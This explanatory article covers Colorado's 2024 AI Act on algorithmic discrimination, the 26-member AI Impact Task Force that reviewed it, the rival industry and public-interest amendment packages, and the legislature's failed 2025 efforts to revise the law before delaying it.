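# The Colorado Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force and the Revision of the Colorado AI Act

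## What was the Colorado AI Act, and why was a task force set up to revise it?

The Colorado Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force is a 26-member advisory body that the Colorado legislature created in 2024 to study how the state should protect consumers and workers from harmful uses of artificial intelligence (AI). Most of its work concerned the Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205), which Governor Jared Polis signed on May 17, 2024. The act was the first broad US state law on AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical treatment. It was due to take effect on February 1, 2026, but the legislature delayed it in 2025 and replaced it with a narrower law in May 2026, before it took effect.

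The Colorado AI Act was meant to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful differential treatment or impact, on grounds such as race, sex, age or disability, that results from using an AI system. It placed duties on developers, the businesses that build or substantially modify AI systems, and on deployers, the businesses that use them.

### One job applicant under the 2024 law

Suppose a Colorado resident applies for a job at a company with 200 employees. The company uses a résumé-screening tool it bought from a software firm. The tool scores each résumé out of 100, and a recruiter interviews the applicants with the highest scores. This applicant scores 58 and gets no interview. In this example, the software firm is the developer and the employer is the deployer.

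Most of the duties depended on whether the system was "high-risk". Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), a system was high-risk if it made a consequential decision or was a "substantial factor" in making one. A consequential decision had a material legal or similarly significant effect on a person's access to, or the terms of, education, employment, financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. Choosing whom to interview for a job would very likely have counted, since the employment category included employment opportunities.

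A substantial factor had to assist in making the decision, be capable of altering the outcome, and come from an AI system. The score of 58 meets all three conditions even if a recruiter makes the final decision, because the definition covered any AI prediction or recommendation about a person that a business used as a basis for its decision. No one had to show that the score had changed the result. A tool that only converted résumés into a common format would probably have been excluded under an exception for narrow procedural tasks. Spreadsheets, calculators and spell-checkers were also exempt, unless they became a substantial factor in a consequential decision.

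The software firm had to give the employer a file of documents about the tool. The file had to cover:

- the tool's purpose, its foreseeable uses and its known harmful uses
- the type of data that the firm had trained it on, in summary, and how the firm had checked that data for bias
- its known limitations, including any risk of algorithmic discrimination
- how the firm had tested it before sale
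- how a person should use and monitor it

An employer that buys software needed this information for its own assessment but can seldom get it alone. The firm also had to post a public summary of its high-risk systems and how it managed their risks. If it learned that the tool had caused algorithmic discrimination, or was reasonably likely to have done so, it had 90 days to tell the attorney general and every deployer it knew of. The firm could withhold trade secrets.

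Both businesses had a duty to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. If the tool marked down career gaps, and therefore people who had stopped work because of a disability, the legal question would have been whether the firm and the employer had taken reasonable steps to foresee and prevent that. A business that met the law's other requirements, and any rules the attorney general added, was presumed to have used reasonable care, though the attorney general could try to rebut that presumption.

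The employer needed a risk management program that was reasonable in light of a recognized standard, such as the AI framework from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology. It also needed an impact assessment, a written review of the tool's purpose, data, performance, discrimination risks and safeguards. The employer had to repeat the assessment every year and within 90 days of any substantial modification, and keep the records for three years after it stopped using the tool. It also had to conduct a separate annual review to check that the tool was not causing algorithmic discrimination.

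Before the decision, the employer would have had to tell the applicant that it was using a high-risk system, describe the system in plain language and provide a contact. After the rejection, it would have had to give its principal reasons, including how far and in what way the score had contributed, what type of data the tool had processed and where the data came from. If the tool had misread the dates of a previous job, the applicant could have corrected them. The applicant could also have appealed, and the appeal would have had to allow for human review where technically feasible.

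With fewer than 50 employees, the employer could have skipped the risk management program, the impact assessment and the public statement on its website if it met certain conditions. For example, it could not train the tool on its own data and had to use the tool as the developer intended. It would still have had a duty of care and would have had to provide the notice, the explanation and the appeal.

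Only the attorney general could enforce the Colorado AI Act, by treating a violation as an unfair trade practice. An applicant who suspected discrimination could not have sued under the Act, but could still have brought claims under other laws. A business had a defense if it found and fixed a violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review and otherwise followed a recognized risk framework. But the Act gave businesses no grace period to fix a violation after a warning from the attorney general, and industry later asked for one.

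### The governor's reservations

Polis's administration was among those who urged Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, the bill's main sponsor, to turn it into a task force instead, according to The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* (2024). The attorney general's office, by contrast, testified that the bill had too few guardrails. Rodriguez had drafted the bill with Connecticut state senator James Maroney, who was sponsoring an identical one, so that the two bills could serve as a model for other states. After Connecticut's governor announced that he would veto Maroney's bill, Rodriguez went ahead alone, and the Colorado bill passed the Senate 28–7 and the House 41–22.

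Polis signed the act "with reservations", as he told legislators in a letter. His most basic objection, quoted in Route Fifty's *Colorado becomes first state with sweeping artificial intelligence regulations* (2024), was that discrimination laws generally target intentional conduct, while this one regulated "the results of AI system use, regardless of intent". He asked the legislature to reexamine this approach. The statute was somewhat narrower than he described, since it covered only "unlawful" differential treatment or impact and so relied on existing discrimination law for its limits. Still, an employer could have breached its duty of care without meaning to disadvantage anyone.

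Polis's other objections were practical. The law firm DLA Piper (2024) noted his complaint that the law created a "complex compliance regime" for developers and deployers, with only narrow exceptions. He also feared a patchwork of state rules and preferred a federal approach. Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024) reported that he told industry and others to use the time before 2026 to "fine tune the provisions".

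Industry took up the invitation within a week. On May 24, organizations representing thousands of companies sent Polis a joint letter, AFSA's *SB24-205, Industry Concerns* (2024). They thanked him for his signing statement but said that the overwhelming majority of their concerns remained unaddressed.

On June 13, less than four weeks after the signing, Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and Rodriguez published a joint letter promising to revise the law before it took effect. They wrote that homegrown businesses feared high costs from a broad definition of AI combined with duties to disclose in advance. They planned to narrow the definition to the most high-risk systems and to focus regulation on developers rather than on smaller companies that use AI inside software they have bought. Investigations by the attorney general after the fact would replace proactive disclosure, and the right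 of appeal would mean a complaint to the attorney general. They would also look for ways to help early-stage companies, and they were open to delaying the law so that it could match rules elsewhere.

These were large changes for the applicant with the score of 58. The appeal would have gone to a state office with discretion over which cases to pursue, instead of to the employer that had made the decision. Depending on the drafting, the applicant might also have lost the advance notice. Rodriguez's signature is the surprising one because the letter opened several central provisions of his own bill to negotiation. The letter did not bind the legislature, and no consumer or labor group had signed it.

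### A separate act created the task force

The three officials wrote that their talks would complement the work of a task force that the legislature had already established. A different bill from the same session, the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 24-1468* (2024), created this Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force. It replaced an existing task force on facial recognition services, and the bill repealed the section of law that had established the earlier group.

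The legislature created the task force through HB 24-1468, which it passed before its session ended on May 8, and so before Governor Polis wrote his signing letter. Polis signed the bill and filled six of the 26 seats, but some accounts, including Baker Donelson's law firm summary *The Colorado AI Act Shuffle*, credit him with launching the task force to sort out the disputes over the Act. The confusion is understandable because his administration had argued for a task force, and in autumn 2025 he convened a separate body, the Colorado AI Policy Working Group, which the press often calls a task force too.

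HB 24-1468 does not mention SB 24-205 at all. It directed the task force to propose policy on ten issues:

- the definitions of key terms, and the types of system that state law should cover
- notice, explanation and other disclosure by companies
- protection of disproportionately affected communities and workers from algorithmic discrimination
- a code of conduct or best practices for judging whether a system is ethical and equitable
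- quantitative benchmarks for measuring algorithmic discrimination
- ways for agencies, companies and outside auditors to monitor systems and verify companies' claims
- the gathering and sharing of the data that such checks need
- how the state could obtain the expertise to govern AI
- stronger commitments from developers and deployers
- facial recognition and biometric technology, the old task force's subject

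Several of these are research problems. A numerical test for algorithmic discrimination, for instance, would be hard for any committee to settle in a few months. Appointments to the task force were due before August 1, 2024, and its first meeting by September 1. It had to meet at least five times and report to the legislature's Joint Technology Committee and the governor's office by February 1, 2025. Members other than legislators served without pay. Because the Colorado AI Act was due to take effect a year after the report deadline, and its authors had said publicly that it needed changes, the task force focused mostly on revising the Act.

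### The 26 seats

HB 24-1468 spread the power to choose members among five elected leaders and reserved two seats for state officials.

| Who chose | Seats | Whom the seats were for |
|---|---|---|
| Governor | 6 | An advocate for people who have experienced algorithmic discrimination; a statewide business organization; small business; experts in health care or bioscience, security technology, and finance |
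| President of the Senate | 7 | A senator; labor; civil liberties; law enforcement; a deployer; a privacy nonprofit with developers and deployers as members; an academic or nonprofit expert on AI law |
| Speaker of the House | 7 | A representative; disability; technology and civil rights; consumers and the First Amendment; education; a developer; an academic or nonprofit expert on past AI rules |
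| Senate minority leader | 2 | A senator; an industry association |
| House minority leader | 2 | A representative; an expert in measuring bias |
| None (held by office) | 2 | The attorney general and the state's chief information officer, or their designees |

Senate President Steve Fenberg also picked the first chair, Rodriguez, and the Speaker picked the vice chair, Representative Brianna Titone. Fenberg, Rodriguez and Titone had all sponsored SB 24-205, and Titone was also the first-named sponsor of HB 24-1468. The chair and vice chair were therefore reviewing a law they had written. They knew the text and could carry amendments through the legislature, but they were hardly neutral about whether the law should survive. The other two lawmakers on the task force, Senator Mark Baisley and Representative Ron Weinberg, were Republicans.

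Of the remaining members whose affiliations are on record, four came from industry. Loren Furman headed the Colorado Chamber of Commerce. The Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force's *Agenda* (2024) for its October meeting listed Ruthie Barko of TechNet, a trade association of technology companies; Jon Nordmark of the software company Iterate.ai; and Luke Swanson of Ibotta, a cash-back shopping company. The same agenda placed three members on a public interest panel: Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports, Anaya Robinson of the American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado, and Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights nonprofit. Two others did not fit neatly into either group. The task force's *Report and Recommendations* (2025) identified Margot Kaminski as a professor at the University of Colorado Boulder and Tatiana Rice as a member of the Future of Privacy Forum,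 a think tank.

Several of these people had already argued over the same text. Barko had worked with the sponsors on amendments while the bill was moving through the legislature, and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce's *Colorado Chamber President and CEO Loren Furman Appointed to Artificial Intelligence Impact* credited Furman with a critical role in negotiating it. By their descriptions, seven seats went to business, two more (the privacy nonprofit and the health technology expert) were close to business, and six went to advocates for consumers, workers and people at risk of discrimination. Neither side could reach the 14 members needed for a majority without legislators, officials or academics. HB 24-1468 did not specify how many members had to back a recommendation.

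A task force of organizations' delegates was better placed to identify disagreements than to draft a bill that every party would accept. Delegates can explain their organization's position well but cannot easily give it up, especially when the real bargaining will happen later in the legislature. Byte Back's *Colorado AI Impact Task Force Holds Final Hearing and Issues Report* describes how the members split into a public interest coalition and a technology industry coalition. The task force's report sorted their disputes by how close each was to resolution.

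### The task force's legal life

HB 24-1468 directed the task force to continue meeting as necessary after it reported. The act repeals the task force on September 1, 2027, the repeal date already set for the facial recognition task force. Before then, it must go through a sunset review, Colorado's procedure for deciding whether a public body should continue.

The Colorado Office of Policy, Research and Regulatory Reform (COPRRR) carries out the review. Its *Reviews in Progress* lists "Artificial Intelligence & Biometric Technologies" among the advisory committees under review in 2026. According to the Legislative Council Staff, the legislature's nonpartisan research service, one report covers all such committees and recommends whether to continue them. That report was due in October 2026. In August, the Colorado General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force* page still described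 the review as under way and showed no hearing dates.

The recommendation does not decide whether the task force continues. Under the statute as FindLaw reproduces it, a legislative committee considers that question and may propose a bill to continue the task force. Without such a bill, the task force lapses. Since the legislature has replaced the law that took up most of the task force's time, the case for renewal would have to rest on its other assigned subjects, such as biometrics, benchmarks for discrimination and the state's own expertise in AI.

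## What did the task force hear, and what did it recommend?

The task force met six times between August 29, 2024 and January 31, 2025. The first meeting covered the task force's charge and procedures. On September 16, Margot Kaminski explained legal and technical definitions of AI, Tatiana Rice compared the Colorado AI Act with other state bills, and Meghan Pensyl spoke for BSA, a trade association of software companies. Companies and public interest groups testified on October 21. On November 13, the members heard from the state's information technology and trade offices and from the attorney general's staff. Industry groups and public interest groups presented rival amendments on December 20. The members discussed their recommendations on January 31, the day before the report was due.

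### Startups and large companies on October 21

The Colorado Sun's *Task force talks revisions to Colorado's controversial artificial intelligence law* (2024) reports that local founders had the most heated exchanges with the task force. Luke Swanson of Ibotta asked whether his company's cash rebates for shoppers counted as "financial services". Liz Giorgi, who runs Soona, a 110-person company that makes product pictures for online shops, asked whether using AI to enhance photographs of a medical device counted as providing health care. Three attorneys had given her three different answers before a task force member told her no.

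Jon Nordmark's company, Iterate.ai, sells technology that customers use to build and train their own AI systems. He argued that to comply, the company would have to know everything its customers did with the technology, and that with about 100 employees it could not afford to find out.

Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology complained afterward that the founders "kept talking about things that the law does not cover". He was probably right about Giorgi's photographs, since the Act applied to decisions about whether a person could get health care or on what terms. But a small company with no lawyer on staff still has to pay for legal advice to find out that a law does not apply to it.

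The large companies were much less worried. Ryan Hagemann of IBM thought the law was in "relatively good shape", though he did not find the startups' worries unreasonable. Ryan Harkins of Microsoft praised the duty of care but objected to the requirement that developers notify the attorney general when a system was "reasonably likely" to have caused discrimination. He expected it to flood the office with unnecessary notices. Alice Friend of Google wanted different rules for different industries. Seth Sternberg, a task force member who heads the home-care company Honor, thought staffing explained the difference between large companies and startups. He said large companies could have 1,000 people working on compliance, while the startups were "existentially scared for their lives".

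### The rival packages of December 20

By December, the Colorado Technology Association, TechNet, and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce had combined their requests in a 17-page draft, *Proposals to Amend SB 24-205 as Enacted* (2024). Mark Champoux presented it for them. His slides, *Proposals to Improve SB24-205* (2024), began with the June letter from Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez. Much of the draft turned that letter's promises into statutory wording.

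Scherer and Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports presented the other package for a coalition of 13 labor, consumer, disability and civil rights organizations. In a letter published by the Consumer Federation of America, the coalition urged legislators to keep the Act's strongest provisions and add to them. Its slides, *Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205) Coalition Letter*, contained the details.

| Provision | Industry groups | Public interest groups |
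|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic discrimination | Define it as a violation of existing anti-discrimination law, instead of "unlawful differential treatment or impact" | No new definition in the slides; extend impact assessments to the tool's validity and to violations of consumer, labor and other laws |
| Substantial factor | Clarify the definition; wording still under review | Keep the 2024 definition or broaden it |
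| Duty of care | Limit it to known risks; treat compliance with the statute as reasonable care | Prohibit the sale or use of discriminatory systems, whatever care a business took |
| Trade secrets | Also protect other "confidential or proprietary" information | Delete the exemption if legislators reopen it |
| Appeal | Replace it with an opportunity to report concerns to the attorney general | Keep it, and remove the exception for cases where an appeal is not in the person's "best interest" |
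| Opportunity to cure | Allow 90 days to fix a violation after the attorney general's notice | Allow it only for inadvertent violations that affected fewer than 100 people and that reasonable diligence could not have revealed |
| Reports to the attorney general | End unprompted reports; allow demands for documents only with reasonable cause | No change in the slides; give consumers the results of impact assessments |
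| Private lawsuits | Keep the ban | Let consumers and local district attorneys sue |

Industry groups also wanted to delay the Act until February 1, 2027, stop the attorney general from adding requirements by rule, and exempt lenders covered by the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

The two packages would have treated the job applicant with the score of 58 differently. The industry draft added an exemption for AI that performs "a preparatory task" before an assessment. An employer could have argued that scoring résumés only prepares for the recruiter's decision, and that the Act therefore did not apply. If the Act did apply, the applicant would have learned that AI was a substantial factor in the rejection, which system the employer had used, and how to report a concern to the attorney general. But judging by how the draft renumbered the clause, the applicant would have lost the right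 to learn the reasons for the rejection and to correct wrong data. TechNet's *AI Impact Task Force Presentation* (2024) had already called the right of appeal "untenable in its current form".

Under the coalition's proposals, the employer would have had to tell the applicant in advance which characteristics the tool measured, how it measured them and why they were relevant to the job. After a rejection, the employer would have had to explain, where possible, what the applicant could do to get a different result. The coalition took that idea from Minnesota's privacy law and added that a company should not be allowed to use a system if it could not explain the system's decisions in this way.

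### Could a developer foresee the risks?

Industry's best argument was that a business cannot comply with a duty if it cannot tell where the duty ends. The associations objected that the Act expected developers to "anticipate or predict" how others would use their systems. A developer can test a product for the uses it intends and describes in its contracts, but as Nordmark had explained, it has much less control over what a customer later does with the product. The associations therefore wanted to drop "reasonably foreseeable" risks from the developer's duties and keep only known ones.

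The argument is stronger against the documentation requirement than against the duty of care, which in the 2024 act already covered only the risks of a developer's "intended and contracted uses". The documentation developers gave deployers also had to describe reasonably foreseeable uses. Legislators could have narrowed that requirement without changing the duty of care.

A duty limited to known risks would also give developers a reason not to look for them. If the résumé tool marked down career gaps and the software firm had never tested for disability bias, the firm could say it knew of no risk. Harkins, whose company had more to lose from the duty than most, had called a standard of "known or reasonably foreseeable risks" a reasonable place to start.

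Chamber of Progress, a technology association, raised a different objection in *Implementation and potential modification of SB 24-205* (2025). It argued that by regulating a technology, the legislature had subjected automated decisions to more scrutiny than equally discriminatory decisions made without software. It preferred to rely on existing civil rights law and fill any gaps sector by sector. The coalition wanted special rules because one biased system could violate the rights of thousands or millions of people.

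### The self-exemption argument and New York City's hiring law

The public interest groups cared most about the definition of "substantial factor" because it determined which systems the Act covered. People often do not know that a company is using an automated system, or how. If the law covers only systems that dominate a decision, each company decides privately whether its own system does. A company that decides it is exempt discloses nothing, so nobody outside knows there is a decision to challenge. In CPR News' *As Colorado refines its law on AI discrimination, privacy and consumer groups*, Gedye said she preferred a rule covering any system that could influence the outcome.

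The coalition's evidence came from New York City. Since July 2023, the city's Local Law 144 has required employers that use automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and notify applicants. The law applies only if the employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those reached by people.

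In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) studied what employers did in response. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for the audits and notices of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined job seeker might. The researchers counted audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%); 11 employers had published both. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, they counted 14 audits and 12 notices. They also emailed the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said that the law did not apply to them.

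The coalition told the task force that companies had "almost totally ignored" the law, but the study does not establish that. Some employers may not have used a covered tool, and others may have sent notices only to applicants, and the students did not apply. Wright and colleagues used the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider cannot tell whether an employer is breaking the law or is exempt from it.

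This uncertainty supports the coalition's argument better than the low percentages do. Two employers could use the same software and have different legal duties because one said it gave the score less weight. The published audits may also be unrepresentative. Only nine of 386 measurements comparing how different groups fared fell below 0.8, a common warning level for possible discrimination. Auditors in a companion study said some clients had paid for audits and then not published them. *Null Compliance* recommended defining a law's scope by a system's purpose, regardless of how an employer claims to use it.

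Consumer Reports, which belonged to the coalition and had a seat on the task force, helped conduct the study, according to its *New Research*. The comparison with Colorado is also imperfect because New York's enforcement agency can investigate only in response to complaints, whereas the Colorado attorney general could have demanded a company's records. Some of New York's low numbers may therefore reflect weak enforcement more than narrow scope.

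BSA's separate markup of the Colorado General Assembly's bill came closer to New York's narrow test than the associations' joint draft did. It counted an AI output as a substantial factor only if the output "alters the outcome" of a decision, while under the 2024 law the output only had to be capable of doing so. To apply BSA's test to the score of 58, someone would have to work out whether the recruiter would have interviewed the applicant without the score, and most of the evidence would be available only to the employer.

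### Clauses that were already compromises

Labor and consumer groups had opposed the original bill in 2024, and many of the clauses that industry now wanted to weaken were compromises those groups had reluctantly accepted. The coalition also warned the task force that if legislators reopened those clauses, the groups would push to strengthen them.

Their example was the trade secret provision. The original bill had let companies withhold trade secrets and anything else they considered "confidential or proprietary". Public interest groups rejected this because a company could apply that label to almost any business information. The compromise protected only trade secrets and required companies to tell consumers when they withheld one. The industry draft would have restored "confidential or proprietary".

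The opportunity to cure had a similar history, and industry's own notes described it as "part of earlier versions of the bill". Titone also told CPR News that the Act's backers had made compromises to get it passed. In October, Rodriguez had warned industry, telling the task force that he could probably get "a lot stronger policy than this" if he put the question to voters.

### The four categories

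In its February 2025 report, the Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force recommended further talks and sorted the proposed changes into four categories, without adopting either package.

The first was "apparent consensus", which covered "a handful of relatively minor proposed changes". The task force thought legislators should adopt these unless someone raised a strong objection that it had not fully considered. It did not identify any of the changes.

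Next came issues on which both sides accepted that there was a problem but disagreed about the details of a solution. With more time, the task force thought, they could agree on:

- a more specific definition of consequential decisions
- the lists of exemptions
- the information that developers give deployers
- the timing of impact assessments and the events that trigger them

A third category held changes that depended on other parts of the Act. For example, the importance of the definition of algorithmic discrimination depended on what developers and deployers had to do to prevent discrimination and how the state would enforce those duties. Public interest groups might accept fewer reports to the attorney general if consumers received better disclosures and explanations. The task force also suggested negotiating the requirements for deployers' risk management programs and impact assessments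 together.

The last example in this category was the definition of "intentional and substantial modification", the kind of change to a system that triggered a new impact assessment. The task force thought the dispute might no longer matter if deployers assessed their systems at fixed intervals. This was too optimistic, because the definition also helped determine who counted as a developer. An employer that retrained the résumé tool on its own data might still have needed to know whether it had taken on a developer's duties.

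The final category was "firm disagreement". The task force made no substantive recommendation on these issues and hoped for "creative solutions" to:

- the definition of substantial factor
- the duty of care, including whether to keep it or replace it with something stricter or looser
- the exemption for deployers with fewer than 50 employees
- whether to give businesses an opportunity to cure
- the trade secret exemptions
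- the right of appeal
- the scope of the attorney general's rulemaking, and potentially the date on which the law would take effect

None of the lists includes private lawsuits, which the coalition had asked for and industry opposed. The lists give only examples, so the omission does not mean that either side had conceded.

### Changes after the January 30 draft

The task force had been more hopeful a day before its last meeting. Its January 30 draft, *Final Recommendations* (2025), listed trade secrets, the attorney general's rulemaking and the law's timing among the issues on which agreement seemed achievable. The final report moved them to "firm disagreement". The achievable category went from six items to four, and the hardest one from five to seven. The other changes were small. The final version called for "reworking" the exemptions to address both sides' concerns, where the draft had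 said "crafting", and it added that legislators should consult the attorney general's office about companies' reports to it.

Byte Back's account of the January 31 meeting explains the change on trade secrets fairly well. Business members argued that disclosing how a system worked could expose proprietary information to competitors and foreign adversaries, citing the progress of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Public interest members replied that the Act required only limited transparency, to show that a company was complying and did not discriminate. Leading members named trade secrets and disclosure as the main issues on which they did not expect agreement. The draft's optimism was already hard to justify, because industry wanted to widen the exemption and the coalition was threatening to abolish it.

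There is less evidence on the other two items, rulemaking and the law's timing. Rulemaking may have moved because members also disagreed at that meeting about the attorney general's role in enforcing transparency. The law's timing may have moved with it because the draft listed the two together. They were also connected in practice. Privacy Daily's *Colo. AI Task Force Seeks More Time on Thorny Issues* (2025) reported that Weiser planned to write rules only after the legislature had amended the Act. Slow negotiations would therefore have left businesses less time to prepare for February 2026.

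The members also argued about small businesses. Some wanted to extend the exemption to developers, while others feared this would weaken accountability. One member proposed covering every company but varying the requirements by size. Titone thought the number of people a company affected mattered more than the size of its staff. Rodriguez told the members that talks would continue and that the legislature would eventually amend the Act.

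### Measured against its charge

The report made no recommendation on several of the ten issues that the Colorado General Assembly had assigned to the task force. It contained no numerical measure of algorithmic discrimination, no code of conduct and nothing on facial recognition or biometrics. It also did not address how the state should acquire the expertise to govern AI, though officials from the state's technology office had testified.

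The short timetable and the members' opposing interests excuse some of this, and the Act's disputed clauses were more urgent than a code of conduct. The report also identified the clauses that legislators would probably have to negotiate together.

The report's lack of detail is harder to excuse on the points where the members agreed. It offered no statutory wording, even for changes the task force believed legislators should adopt. Both camps had submitted drafts in December, but legislators would have had to compare them to guess which minor changes had general support.

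## Why did the attempts to amend the law in 2025 end in a delay?

The legislature tried to amend the Colorado AI Act in its regular session, which ended on May 7, 2025, and again in a six-day special session in August. Both attempts to rewrite the Act failed, and in August legislators settled for delaying its start from February 1 to June 30, 2026. Rodriguez and Titone, the task force's chair and vice chair, sponsored the main bill each time. Several other task force members testified or voted against those bills.

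### What SB 25-318 would have changed

Rodriguez and Titone introduced *Senate Bill 25-318* (Colorado General Assembly, 2025) on April 28, nine days before the session ended. The bill addressed all four issues that the task force had thought it could resolve with more time, and all seven on which its members firmly disagreed. Many of the changes resembled proposals that one camp or the other had made in December 2024.

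| Issue | SB 25-318 | Closer to |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic discrimination | Define it as using AI in a way that violates existing anti-discrimination law | Industry groups |
| Duty of care | Repeal it | Neither; industry had asked only to narrow it |
| Reports to the attorney general | End unprompted reports of discrimination | Industry groups |
| Appeal | Allow it only for decisions based on wrong data or unlawful information, and never for a job that someone else has filled | Industry groups |
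| Notice before a decision | Add what the system measures about a person, how, and why it is relevant | Public interest groups |
| Impact assessment | Add the system's validity and the risk of breaking labor, consumer and privacy laws | Public interest groups |
| Defense for businesses that fix a violation | Limit it to inadvertent violations that affect fewer than 1,000 people, fixed within seven days of discovery | Public interest groups |

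The bill kept the "substantial factor" test for notices and explanations. But it would have required risk management programs, impact assessments, corrections and appeals only where a business used an AI output "without meaningful human involvement". Most duties and all enforcement would have started on January 1, 2027, but consumer notices would have started on May 1, 2026.

Repealing the duty of care would have removed an obligation on businesses, but also a protection for them: the presumption that a business which followed the Act had used reasonable care. According to Consumer Reports' *What You Need to Know About Colorado’s AI Law*, public interest groups wanted to remove that presumption because it implied a lower standard for discrimination by algorithm than for other discrimination.

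The bill also adopted the task force's idea of assessing systems at fixed intervals, and would have required deployers to repeat the assessment every year but not after each substantial modification. It would generally have treated anyone who modified a system used in consequential decisions as a developer, which settled a question the task force's suggestion had left open.

For the job applicant with the score of 58, an exemption for hiring mattered more than any of this. It would have covered AI that employers used to recruit outside candidates, at first for employers of any size, then for those with fewer than 500 employees, and from April 2029 for those with fewer than 250. The limit would have dropped to 15 in April 2030. Until then, the applicant's 200-person employer would not have had to give the applicant notice, an explanation or a chance to correct errors. It would only have had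 to use the tool as the developer intended, keep the tool from learning from the employer's own data, and share any suitable impact assessment the developer had supplied.

### Why Rodriguez killed his own bill

Kjersten Forseth, a lobbyist for the labor federation Colorado AFL-CIO, complained that industry had received "90% of what they wanted" and still objected. The hiring exemption partly supports her complaint. But companies had a week to read the 36-page bill, and parts of it added to their work. Seth Sternberg, the task force member who runs Honor, told The Colorado Sun (2025) that the bill was "a last minute, poorly executed patch".

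Ruthie Barko of TechNet thought that "substantial factor" was still too vague and that seven days was too little time to fix a violation. Jenifer Waller of the Colorado Bankers Association feared that banks would have to notify a customer each time they blocked a suspicious card payment. The bill exempted anti-fraud tools, but not when they were a substantial factor in a consequential decision, and its definition of such decisions included banking transactions. A separate clause preserved companies' ability to prevent fraud but did not clearly excuse them from sending notices.

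Attorney General Weiser, whose office had a seat on the task force, also objected to the bill. In *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318* (2025), he called it inadequate and recommended a one-year delay if legislators could not fix it. He wanted to move impact assessments from deployers to developers, because many organizations that buy AI were unprepared to do them and enforcing the requirement against all of them would overwhelm his staff.

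Nobody testified in support of the bill at the committee hearing on May 5. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25-318* (2025) lists two task force members among the opponents: Jon Nordmark of Iterate.ai and Brittany Morris Saunders, president of the Colorado Technology Association. Barko asked for amendments, and Forseth was neutral.

Rodriguez had planned an amendment to drop the bill's contents and delay the Act to April 14, 2026. He asked Saunders whether the bill was at least an improvement, and she replied that if her board thought so, it would have asked for amendments instead of opposing the bill. She wanted a delay until the end of 2026. Rodriguez then abandoned his amendment. Senator Mark Baisley, another task force member, offered one that would have delayed the Act until January 1, 2027, according to The Sum & Substance's *In a surprise move, legislators kill bill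 to loosen AI regulations*. It failed 3–4, with Republicans for it and Democrats against. The committee then voted 5–2, with Baisley opposed, for Rodriguez's motion to postpone the bill indefinitely, which killed it.

Rodriguez said he had realized a couple of weeks earlier that the bill was not reaching a consensus, and that "both sides were not happy" with it. The privacy lawyer David Stauss told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that he thought the bill had failed partly because developers and deployers could not agree on who was responsible for how a business used a model after its release. Developers and deployers disagreed about this again in August.

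### The letter and the midnight deadline

Later on May 5, Governor Polis and Weiser wrote to legislators asking them to delay the Act until January 2027. Denver Mayor Mike Johnston, US Senator Michael Bennet, and US Representatives Joe Neguse and Brittany Pettersen also signed the letter. All six were Democrats, as were the sponsors they were trying to overrule. They argued that more time would make the law "effective and implementable" (quoted in Draplin, 2025, *Lawmakers make no revisions to Colorado artificial intelligence law*).

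It was too late to start a new bill, so on the evening of May 6, Representative William Lindstedt tried to attach the delay to SB 25-322, a bill on how the attorney general handled consumer protection claims. His amendment, the Colorado General Assembly's *SB322_L.005* (2025), would have moved most of the Act to January 1, 2027. The duty to tell people that they were interacting with an AI system would still have taken effect on February 1, 2026, and would have expanded to include telling them when such a system was the "principal basis" for a consequential decision.

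The House had to give SB 25-322 preliminary approval by midnight to leave time for final votes the next day. Colorado Politics' *Fix to 2024 AI bill causes tension, Democrat legislator sinks efforts* (2025) describes how Titone stopped the bill. House leaders limited debate to an hour, rejected Titone's alternative date of April 14, 2026, and got the bill through on a voice vote after 11:30 p.m. The House still had to approve a report on that debate, and a motion to prevent members from proposing changes to the report failed 30–34. Titone then talked through a series of amendments until 11:59, and the bill died.

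Titone thought the February deadline would make everyone work harder on a compromise, and that companies given more time would "try to repeal the law". She also suggested in The Sum & Substance's *Late-night legislative drama attempts to extend deadline for implementation of artificial-intelligence regulations* (2025) that the task force could start meeting again.

### Four bills in August

Polis called a special session for August 21, mainly to close a budget gap of about $750 million. He also put the AI law on the agenda, partly because of its cost to the state. Taft's *Colorado Gives Businesses Breathing Room Before AI Act Takes Effect* gives the state budget director's estimate of $2.5 million to $5 million a year and Polis's figure of up to $6 million. Even the highest estimate was less than 1% of the gap, so pressure from businesses and local governments probably mattered more. On the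 first day of the session, according to Colorado Politics (2025), the mayors of Colorado's three largest cities wrote that the state "cannot afford" the Act in its current form. Rodriguez had wanted to negotiate over the summer and pass a bill in January.

Legislators introduced four competing bills, summarized in the Colorado Chamber's *Tech Alliance Takes Positions on AI Legislation in 2025 Special Session* (2025).

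| Bill | Approach | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SB25B-004, from Rodriguez, Titone and Representative Jennifer Bacon | Replace the Act with disclosure duties and shared liability | Passed as a change of date |
| HB25B-1008, from Representative Michael Carter and others, with industry backing | Apply existing consumer protection and anti-discrimination laws to AI, and tell people in some cases that they are dealing with AI | A House committee reduced it to a delay until October 2026 |
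| HB25B-1009 | Limit the Act to employment and public safety, exempt some small businesses and local governments, and delay it to August 1, 2027 | Did not pass |
| SB25B-008, from Baisley | Repeal the Act and affirm that existing consumer protections apply whatever technology a business uses | A Senate committee killed it 3–2 on August 21 |

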